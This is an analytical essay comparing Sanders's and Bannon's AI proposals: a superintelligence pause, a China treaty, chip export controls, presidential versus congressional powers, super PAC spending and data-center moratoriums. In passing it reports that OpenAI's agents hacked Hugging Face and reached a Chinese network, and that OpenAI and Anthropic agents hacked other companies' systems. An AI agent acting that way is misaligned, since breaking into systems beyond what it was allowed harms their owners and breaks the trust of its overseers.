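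Neither man is on record as replying to Johnson directly, but each has an answer. Sanders rejects the idea of a race that one country can win, and a treaty would bind China too. His bill weakens this answer because it would start the American pause at once, without waiting for China to agree. An American negotiator would then be asking Xi for concessions in return for a pause the United States had already begun. Sanders could fix this by having Congress make the pause conditional on China's agreement, or by letting it expire after a fixed period unless China accepted similar limits. But if the danger is as close as he believes, he would see any delay as a serious risk.

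Bannon would respond by cutting off what China needs to compete in AI. This is an effective political argument against Johnson, because his party cannot easily accuse others of helping China while its president permits the sale of powerful chips there. As a policy, it works only if the cutoff slows Chinese companies at least as much as new rules would slow American ones. That is easier to achieve with Bannon's approval rule than with Sanders's pause.

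### What Trump and Xi agreed on

Xi's state visit, from September 23 to 25, began on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence bill. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments would need to settle how to treat cases like the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which China might reasonably have wanted to hear about before the agents reached a Chinese network.

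*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, puts AI seventh on its list. The list includes no AI pause or treaty, and no limit on what either country may build. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity. Xi's statement resembles the assembly's message but does not commit him to any action.

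The governments also differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's new name for it, but Xinhua's list uses "AI". Trump told the United Nations that week that all US government documents would use his term. This creates a problem for Sanders, because a treaty to ban superintelligence would then seem to cover translation software and spam filters, and its drafters would need a different word.

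Sanders got more from the summit than Bannon did, though not much. In April he had called the prospect of the two leaders discussing AI safety "a good start", and by September there was a standing dialogue. Bessent, who had attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese researchers, worked on the incident channel in the meetings before the summit. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

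The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing saw its dialogue with the US as a way to move the technology forward, which was not encouraging for anyone who wants a pause. Bessent said on November 11 that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

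The summit produced nothing like the quarantine Bannon wanted, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) described the competition over technology as unresolved. Bessent announced a two-month extension of a trade truce due to expire in November. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), this pushed the question of technology restrictions into the next round of negotiations. The administration was therefore treating restrictions as something to discuss with Beijing, while Bannon wanted them imposed immediately. Bannon also complains about the kind of access to Trump that tech executives had at the state dinner, where Elon Musk sat at the main table with the two presidents and Jeff Bezos was a guest.

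### Whether a cutoff and a treaty could work together

Sanders, too, has proposed cutting off chip exports in some cases. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill mainly about data centers. One clause would bar exports of AI chips to any country that lacks AI safeguards, until it adopts them. Bannon offered China no such option on September 15, because he objects to the party that governs it.

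The clause might not stop sales to China. Xue told Sanders's April meeting that China had laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and that it kept updating its regulations on generative AI. Zeng added that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued measures to prevent chatbots from forming very close, humanlike relationships with children. A Chinese diplomat could cite these rules and ask for the chips. China would probably qualify if Congress counted any regulation of AI as a safeguard, but not if Congress required a halt to superintelligence.

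With a strict definition, the clause could help secure a treaty. If China wants to avoid new export controls, as CSIS argues, the United States could threaten tighter ones and offer to relax them once inspectors had confirmed a pause. The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while restricting trade with it. Through a committee known as CoCom, the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years, including when Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty.

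This is harder with AI than with missiles, because the chips the United States would withhold are also what the inspectors would count. Bannon's campaign against smuggling would help a treaty, because smuggled chips are missing from official records. A complete ban on sales would hurt it, because China would have to rely more on chips from its own manufacturers, such as Huawei, and American officials would know less about how many existed and where they were. Nvidia knows who buys its chips and could in principle build in the monitoring that Shavit proposed. But China would have to accept that, and in 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden "backdoors".

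If the United States cut China off completely and waited before negotiating, China would adapt, and the offer to resume sales would be worth less each year. But if the United States sold chips in exchange for a pause, China could keep them if it later left the treaty. Renting Chinese companies time on chips in monitored data centers outside China would be safer, since the owner could switch off their access. Bannon would presumably reject that as another free ride, but without it or something like it, American negotiators would have little to offer China in return for a pause.

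## Whether Congress or the president should act

Sanders and Bannon both need Trump for their plans on China. Only a president can negotiate the treaty Sanders wants, and Bannon's quarantine would consist mostly of export rules, which the president's Commerce Department writes. They differ over how to restrain American companies. Sanders is trying to pass a law. Stan reports that Bannon told the assembly that Congress would take too long to pass a law that slowed AI down, and that the president would have to act instead.

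Recent history supports Bannon on speed. The main chip controls of October 2022 took effect within two weeks of the Commerce Department announcing them. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time of the assembly, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the elections. A president doesn't need votes from the other party, and existing officials could carry out his order, whereas Sanders's bill relies on a department that doesn't exist yet.

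The case for a law is that it can do more than an executive order and is likely to last longer. A president can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given him. Congress can define new crimes, levy taxes, create agencies and let people sue companies that injure them. Congress is also harder for the AI industry to win over, because the industry needs 41 senators to block a bill but only the president to block an executive order.

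Sanders would still need the president to reach an international agreement on AI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new AI department would work with the State Department to seek such agreements, Roll Call reports, but Congress can't make a president sign one. A treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, a larger share of the vote than his bill needs. Trump could instead make an executive agreement with Xi, which needs no Senate vote, but a later president could abandon it, as Trump did with the Paris climate agreement after Barack Obama had joined it that way.

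### What a president can do without a new law

Four existing powers are the most relevant to a pause on AI, but Congress granted all of them for other purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Effect on AI training inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | Requiring licenses to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad | Little direct effect, though a company may need a license to share controlled technology with foreign employees |
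| Federal purchasing (a 1949 procurement law) | Setting conditions for companies that sell to the government | Binds only companies that want federal contracts |
| Emergency economic powers (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests, once the president declares an emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Little, unless lawyers can tie the training to foreign investors or customers |
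| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first, allocating scarce materials and demanding information from companies | Can force companies to report on training, and might divert some of their computing power |

Bannon's "no chips" demand fits well within the president's power to control exports, and Trump could meet most of it with new Commerce Department rules. Bannon's demand for government approval of new models fits less well. Companies release their models worldwide, so officials could try to treat a release as an export, but they would be stretching a law about sending goods and technology abroad to cover what Americans may use at home.

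In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not let officials stop the training. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In May 2025, his administration announced that it would scrap a Biden rule controlling exports of the most advanced AI models. Companies would have had to comply with the rule two days later.

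Purchasing power gives the government limited leverage over the leading AI companies because they don't depend on its money. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies, including OpenAI. By late September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The contract is worth less than 1% of that sum, so OpenAI could afford to lose it rather than stop training new models.

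Trump used this power against an AI company in February 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order the following month.

Only a statute can create a cabinet department, provide money or define a new crime. But the president can write rules under laws that already carry criminal penalties. Deliberately violating an export control or an emergency economic order can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in Sanders's bill. If a president found a lawful way to put a restriction under one of those laws, deliberate violations could carry that penalty from the first day.

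### One pause, two routes

Suppose that both men wanted the same measure, a pause on every training run above 10^25 operations.

In Congress, the bill would go first to committees, whose Republican chairs could decline to bring it to a vote. Ted Cruz, who wants light regulation, chairs the Senate committee that handles much technology legislation. If the bill reached the Senate floor, 60 of the 100 senators would have to agree to end debate before the Senate could vote on the bill itself. Republicans held 53 seats when Sanders introduced it, so he needed at least 13 of them even if every Democrat and independent supported him.

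A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, but Speaker Mike Johnson largely decides which bills get a vote, and he opposes a moratorium. Supporters could bypass him with a discharge petition, which forces a bill to the floor if 218 members sign it. Because Democrats are in the minority, some Republicans would have to sign, publicly defying their Speaker.

The bill would then go to Trump, who would presumably veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which raises the number of Republican senators Sanders needs from 13 to 20. As long as Trump is president and opposes a slowdown, his veto is therefore a bigger obstacle than the 60-vote rule. Abolishing that rule would let a simple majority of the Senate pass a pause, but Trump could still veto it.

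Senators can get around the 60-vote rule by passing certain budget bills with a simple majority, provided that each clause affects federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. A pause would almost certainly fail that test, but Sanders's 50% tax on AI companies' stock might meet it because it is a tax. A future Democratic majority could therefore find the tax easier to pass than a pause.

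If Congress enacted the pause, the companies could still sue. They might argue that training or publishing a model is protected speech, but they would have a hard time arguing that Congress has no power over a nationwide industry. A later president could end the pause early by choosing a secretary who wrote lax rules. The permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to undo, because only Congress could repeal it.

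The president could act faster than Congress, but on a much weaker legal basis. Trump could declare an emergency and order companies to stop large training runs. A company would probably ask a judge within days to block the order. Government lawyers would then have to name a law that lets a president forbid an American company to run software on its own computers in the United States, and none of the four powers clearly does.

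The Supreme Court has been skeptical of such claims. In 1952 it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. In 2022 it held that a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance, and in February 2026 it ruled that the 1977 emergency law did not authorize Trump's tariffs. Many judges would see a pause on an industry worth trillions of dollars as a similar case. A judge could also let the companies continue training while the case went on.

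A president could avoid most of this by getting the companies to agree. Companies that arrange a slowdown among themselves risk breaking antitrust law, because they are rivals jointly limiting what they make. But the Defense Production Act lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense, and it gives the companies that join a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020, the government took a few months to set up such an agreement to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

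Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all endorsed a slowdown the weekend before the September 2026 assembly, so much of the persuading was already done. Trump could have invited them to put in writing how long it would last, which training runs it would cover and who would check compliance. A voluntary agreement like this is probably the best version of Bannon's plan, because it would be quick and give the companies little reason to sue. But any company could leave if it thought a rival was cheating, and Chinese developers would not be part of it. Trump did bring the leading companies together two weeks later, but for a different purpose.

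### Super PACs and the Bores primary

At the assembly, Sanders challenged the heads of AI companies to stop financing super PACs that campaign against politicians "fighting for serious guardrails on AI", Curi reports. They could do so voluntarily, but Sanders has little legal leverage to make them. Since a federal appeals court ruling in 2010, the government has been unable to cap donations to groups that spend independently of candidates. Greg Casar's agenda calls for abolishing super PACs, according to Straight Arrow News, but that would probably require a court reversal or a constitutional amendment.

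The usual example is Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York. Politico reported that the super PAC spent roughly $8 million on it, not counting other outside groups' spending on either side. That is a very large sum for a House primary. Individuals could give Bores at most $3,500 each for that election, so he would have needed almost 2,300 maximum donations to match it.

Bores's loss doesn't prove that the spending against him caused his defeat. He ran in a crowded race for an open seat, where most candidates lose regardless of spending. The attacks also made him, a state assemblyman, nationally known and let him argue that the industry was afraid of him. Polls from before and after the advertisements, or a comparison with similar candidates the industry didn't target, would help measure the effect.

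The money may have more effect on politicians it was never spent against. Casar told Politico that many consultants were advising clients to avoid AI because "you don't want an AI super PAC to spend millions against you". If he is right, spending $8 million in one district can keep candidates in dozens of others from talking about AI. Casar has an interest in describing his opponents this way, but a cautious candidate could plausibly think like this, and spending records would show little of the effect.

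In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Sanders's request, as worded, would allow such donations and stop only the spending against his side. An executive at a rival company could reasonably object to ending its political spending before the other side does. A request that every AI company stay out of elections would be fairer, though Sanders's allies would lose some help.

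Bannon's route through the president is also exposed to industry money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump, whose signature Bannon needs, according to federal records cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is about three times the reported spending against Bores. The donation doesn't show that Trump changed any policy in return. But a company that wants to influence executive action can concentrate its money on the president's political operation instead of spreading it over many congressional races.

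### The bill after September 15

Casar said around the time of the assembly that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". The next day, Elizabeth Warren supported a pause, which was the first encouraging sign. But Sanders was far short of the votes he needed to carry out the threat in his August letter to AI executives, and one more progressive senator made little difference.

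Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat, introduced their bill on September 23. Neither Roll Call's report that day nor Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a Republican supporter in Congress. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds", noting that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules. The endorsements he describes came from AI company employees and outside experts, not members of Congress.

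The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders was still demanding a ban in a Senate speech. He also declared AI a national emergency in the speech, but only a president can declare one with legal force. If Congress did not pass the bill before its two-year term ended on January 3, 2027, the bill would die, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

They may have more company when they do. In an interview on December 6, Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wanted to halt the construction of new data centers and the sale of powerful chips to China. Slotkin is a former CIA analyst who won her seat in 2024, when Trump carried her state, and she presents the issue as one of national security.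 That makes her a more valuable recruit than Warren. Her position on chips is also close to Bannon's, so her proposal combines the central demand of each man's speech.

Slotkin suggests speeding up Congress by creating a joint committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, established in 1946. That committee could write bills itself, so the House and Senate could start from the same text instead of spending months reconciling two. A similar committee for AI would partly answer Bannon's complaint that a law is too complicated to produce quickly, but it would not stop the president from vetoing one.

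Democrats who might run for president had also become more willing to take positions on AI. In August, almost none would answer a question about Sanders's call for a pause. By late September, Cappelletti reports, potential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his on September 22. A few days earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an executive order to speed up implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order has a firmer legal basis than the kind Bannon wants from Trump, because it relies on a law the state legislature had already passed.

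### What Trump has done with his powers

Bannon's appeal to the president had a discouraging precedent. In the same week in May that Bannon signed the letter asking for mandatory testing and approval, Trump canceled the signing of an AI order because he didn't like the text. He told reporters he wanted nothing to "get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

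The version he signed on June 2 was weaker. Companies could choose to give the government early access to their models, and officials would have 30 days to review them, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) adds that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. On that point it was weaker than Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

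The president did not sound any more willing to act after the assembly. On September 22 he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A week later he invited technology executives to the White House and released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". They also accepted oversight by independent boards.

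Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The vice president spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Mike Johnson joined Trump and the executives for the announcement. That day's executive order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed only the government's name for the technology. Trump also asked Congress to pass a law adopting the new name.

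Bannon could still claim some progress. On September 14 Trump had called existential fears about AI a hoax, but 15 days later he stood beside chief executives who had agreed to outside audits. He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations". On December 3 his AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Congress produced nothing comparable on AI safety in those weeks.

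The timing can't show whether Bannon had much to do with it, because any president might have wanted to be photographed with auditors then. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

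The accord also falls well short of the mandatory tests Bannon requested, along with an official who could keep a model off the market. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors, and a bad result does not automatically stop a release. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires them to, and deceiving the auditors is a crime. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

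Whether Trump might go further depends partly on why he resists. Bannon blames the technology executives around him. If he is right, different advisers could change Trump's mind. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly concerned about what a slowdown would do to the economy. Trump himself said in May and again in September that he wanted to stay ahead of China. The evidence favors Sanders's explanation, because Trump kept to his position even when Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for a slowdown. If the executives controlled his policy as fully as Bannon thinks, Trump should have answered differently that weekend. They may, however, have been asking for less in private than in public.

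Trump therefore blocks Bannon's route to a pause, just as he would veto Sanders's bill. Bannon's route looks more promising for smaller measures. Without asking Congress or halting anyone's research, Trump could require every AI company that sells to the government to meet the accord's terms, with auditors approved by federal officials. The companies have already signed the terms, so they would find it awkward to object. The next president could cancel the requirement on taking office on January 20, 2029, unless Congress had made it law by then.

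## Whether to stop building data centers

Sanders and Bannon have come closer to supporting the same measure on data centers than on any other AI issue. The Jerusalem Post says the Wall Street Journal reported on September 3, 2026, that Bannon had publicly backed Sanders's proposal for a moratorium, a temporary national ban on building data centers. But neither man seems to have asked for one at the assembly twelve days later. Curi mentions no such demand in her account of the two speeches, and the remarks by Sanders that Stan quotes are about jobs, superintelligence and a treaty with China.

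### Why data centers became the target

Residents can fight a data center at a public hearing because it needs land, water, a grid connection and usually a local permit, whereas they have no vote on a new AI model. In September 2025, hundreds of people went to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred of them spoke and that the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township paused data-center development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

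Local campaigns against data centers often succeed. The energy news site Heatmap counted more than 25 projects, worth over $50 billion in planned spending, that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Developers eventually canceled 40% of the projects that met local opposition.

Almost two-thirds of the Howell speakers brought up water, which is also the reason press reports give most often for local opposition nationwide. Understanding AI calls the worry greatly exaggerated because factories, farms and leisure use much more. That argument is good for the national water supply but weaker for a small town whose wells would have to serve one very large new customer.

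The complaint about electricity bills is better supported. A utility may have to build power lines and substations for a data center, and it can recover the cost from all its customers. If it spreads $300 million over a million households, each one eventually pays $300 for equipment it didn't need. In Georgia, Democrats won seats on the state's utility commission for the first time in over 20 years by promising to lower rates.

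Polls show large majorities against having a data center nearby. The Quinnipiac survey that Sanders likes to quote found 65% opposed, and Gallup found 7 in 10 in May. In August, a Heatmap Pro poll found 75% opposed, with more than six in ten strongly opposed, according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026). The pollsters and questions differed, so the apparent rise may not be real. The pollsters also asked people about their own communities, and someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may not object to one in the next state.

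### What the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt

Sanders wants to stop construction only partly because of local harms. He chose data centers because AI development depends on them, and he wanted to slow the technology down while Congress debated rules for it, according to *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on March 25, 2026, and she introduced the House version in late June.

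The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers two kinds of site. The first is a site of any size that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second is any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks, even without proof that its owner uses it for AI. Data centers below the 20-megawatt threshold are therefore not automatically exempt.

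Companies could neither start nor continue building such sites, and they could not upgrade existing ones. Half-finished projects would have to stop. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to:

- require federal review and approval of AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth of AI companies with the public;
- keep new data centers from raising consumers' bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment;
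- let affected communities approve or reject a data center;
- bar government subsidies and require union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Until then, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, power, noise, emissions and jobs.

Some of the conditions are nearly impossible to meet in full. A data center that runs partly on gas-fired electricity adds to climate change, and no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. But the conditions would barely constrain Congress, which could later repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. They work better as an opening offer. Brad Carson, an AI safety advocate, told The Washington Post that if the White House couldn't get the light regulation it wanted, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

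The first condition resembles what Bannon's May letter asked of Trump, but an executive order would not lift this moratorium.

### What Bannon has said about data centers

The evidence that Bannon supports a national moratorium is secondhand. The Jerusalem Post repeats the Journal's report that he backed the proposal, but it quotes him on the importance of the issue, not on the bill. Axios wrote more vaguely the same day that he and Sanders had "found common political cause" against data centers.

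*Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?* (Mitchell, 2026), published a day later, quotes him setting a different condition. He was "adamantly opposed" to data centers unless the companies could make "a very compelling case" for them. He wanted to know what would happen after construction ended and what the companies would use the buildings for. He also complained that they had tried to "muscle local communities" and had not explained the effects on the local economy, energy and water.

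A company could in principle satisfy Bannon by persuading people, but Sanders would make every company wait for Congress. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who now promotes AI, told Mitchell that data centers in Quincy, Washington, a town of 8,500, pay for their own power and cover 57% of property taxes, which helped the town build a hospital and a high school. He also said the poverty rate there had fallen from 29% to 6%, though data centers may not be the only cause. A company that offered a town the same terms today might meet Bannon's test, but under Sanders's bill it would still have to wait for national laws on AI products and the distribution of wealth.

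Bannon's complaint about muscling implies that local people should be able to refuse a data center, but he didn't ask for a legal veto in the interview. He mentioned energy costs but didn't endorse any particular protection from higher energy bills. He seems to oppose most new data centers and to be happy to side with Sanders against them, but he doesn't seem to have committed to the bill's terms.

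Bannon also has a political reason that Sanders doesn't share. He said the companies had been "the ugliest" in exurban and rural communities, where Trump's support is strongest. On August 31, Trump had written that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", which frustrated many of his followers, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Bannon blamed the "Big Tech oligarchs" and said it was their job, not the president's, to make the case for data centers. Blaming the companies could help Trump keep the support of voters who are angry about a data center, even though he wants more built.

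### How politicians have voted and acted

Opposition to data centers is bipartisan, but support for a national halt isn't. The most popular measure in Congress would not stop any construction.

| Measure | Effect | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | National halt until Congress passes AI laws | No Senate co-sponsors and 14 House Democrats by early September 2026 | No vote by then |
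| Ratepayer Protection Act | State regulators must consider charging data centers their full power costs | House vote of 417–3 | Went to the Senate in September |
| Maine's moratorium bill | Temporary statewide halt on large data centers | Majorities in a Democratic legislature | Democratic governor vetoed it |
| New York's moratorium | Statewide halt | Democratic governor | Took effect by executive order |
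| Texas's moratorium | Halt to at least some projects | Republican governor | Issued in August |

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on September 16, the day after the assembly. Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida led the bill. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, called it the first major bill on the costs of the data-center boom to advance through Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposes a moratorium on AI, praised the bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise used the debate to promote the benefits of data centers.

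As Money Talks News' *House Takes ‘Small Step’ to Shield Americans’ Energy Bills From Data Centers* (2026) points out, the Ratepayer Protection Act would only require regulators to consider a rule making companies, not families, pay for the electricity and grid upgrades their data centers need. Regulators could then decide against the rule, so Johnson's statement, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), overstated the bill's effect by saying it would "ensure" that companies paid. Many states are already adopting special rates for very large customers. According to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" that change and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections.

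The 417–3 vote is therefore evidence that both parties fear voters' anger about electricity bills, but it is little evidence of whether they want less AI. Vice President JD Vance argued on August 31 that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where data centers raised bills. If he were right, cheaper electricity would end most of it, and Sanders would lose his best means of getting wider AI laws. But the Howell speakers talked mostly about water, and some wanted to protect the township's rural character. Lower bills would also not address the opposition if, as an unnamed AI advocate told Mitchell, people feel powerless over what technology has done to their lives and oppose data centers as a way of "exerting control".

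In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centers, a temporary ban on new ones of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, sympathized with the ban but vetoed it because legislators had not exempted a popular project planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. They failed to override her veto.

Governors acting alone have moved faster. In late June, no state had successfully put a pause into effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that New York then became the first to do so, by executive order. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had promoted the industry, followed in early August. Moran's *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching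 Halt* (2026) calls Abbott's moratorium "sprawling", while The Jerusalem Post says only that he paused or restricted some projects. These orders support Bannon's view that an executive can act faster than a legislature, though a governor has far more authority over local construction than a president does.

In March, lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering construction bans, but the government relations firm MultiState told The Washington Post that the bills making progress were generally modest and often just meant to gather information about the industry. Its vice president, Morgan Scarboro, saw "no clear partisan divide".

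The issue may become more partisan as elections come to depend on it. Since 2025, advertisements criticizing data centers have appeared in more than 70 House and Senate races. In Ohio, Democrats made data centers a central issue in their campaign against Republican senator Jon Husted, and a Republican campaign memo quoted by Reason (2026) warned that the strategy was working. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that the issue could bring rural and Republican-leaning communities into a bigger Democratic coalition. Republicans who came to agree would have less reason to oppose data centers, and Bannon would find it harder to oppose them without helping Democrats.

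In Congress, the moratorium looks like a progressive cause. The House version had nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Its 14 Democratic supporters in September were fewer than one in ten House Democrats. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has called for a national moratorium, and Elissa Slotkin, a more moderate Democrat, endorsed a halt to new data centers in December. Sanders's bill had no Republican co-sponsors by early September, even if Bannon supports it.

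### Objections to a national moratorium

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, argues that a halt would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI development. Cy McNeill, its senior director of federal affairs, told The Washington Post that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would make the country less competitive. The first point is partly right, because the bill's 20-megawatt test could cover a large site that stores ordinary business data if it uses liquid cooling. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could fix this with a narrower definition, but companies might then describe AI sites as ordinary ones.

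Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, the state with the most data centers, objected that a moratorium would let China move faster, though he too is concerned about AI's possible harms and has worked with Republican senator Josh Hawley on a bill to track the jobs it eliminates. Sanders again answers that he wants a treaty with China, but the moratorium, like the pause in his superintelligence bill, would begin without waiting for one.

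In late November Sanders acknowledged that a data-center ban could cause a recession and blamed the big technology companies for ignoring the consequences, according to *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026), in the conservative site Townhall. Even if the companies are to blame, electricians and builders would lose work they had counted on, and the bill offers them no compensation. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, compared data centers to the timber mills, mines and factories that once supplied middle-class jobs. The comparison is too generous, because data centers take many people to build but few to run. Bannon's question about what happens "over time" is a good reply to Sheehy, but it doesn't help the people who would be building them now.

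Some critics of the industry would rather let local people decide. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* recalls that small towns lost their furniture and textile factories to trade agreements in the 1990s without anyone meaningfully consulting them. It argues that rural counties should be able to pause and debate before their taxes, water and electricity subsidize another upheaval. This position is closer than Sanders's bill to what Bannon told Mitchell.

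Supporters of a national halt reply that local bans push data centers into other communities. After a developer withdrew its plan for a data center in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. Another project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The institute adds that a data center in one town can raise bills throughout a utility's service area, so neighbors who had no say may have to pay. This is a strong case for national rules on who pays, but a weaker one for stopping construction everywhere, including in towns that want it.

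### Why a halt would slow AI only partly

Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would pause construction of data centers, but companies could keep developing AI in existing ones with steadily more efficient methods.

A halt would limit AI companies' total computing power without restricting how they used it. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. If chips became scarce, a company that feared falling behind could raise prices or limit free use, then use the freed chips for research. The moratorium might therefore affect ordinary users well before it affected the most advanced projects. McNeill's warning about rationing is most plausible here, and it also counts against the bill as a safety measure.

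Even a fairly small data center could complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which could finish such a run in about three weeks. It therefore matters that the moratorium also covers smaller AI sites, although those already running could continue to operate.

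The moratorium's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "upgrading". The bill's definition of a data center includes its server racks, so replacing old racks with better ones would probably be illegal. If a court disagreed, a company could double its computing power without a new building by installing chips that did twice as much work for the same electricity. A strict reading would make the moratorium much more effective, and the effect would grow each year as the chips in existing centers aged.

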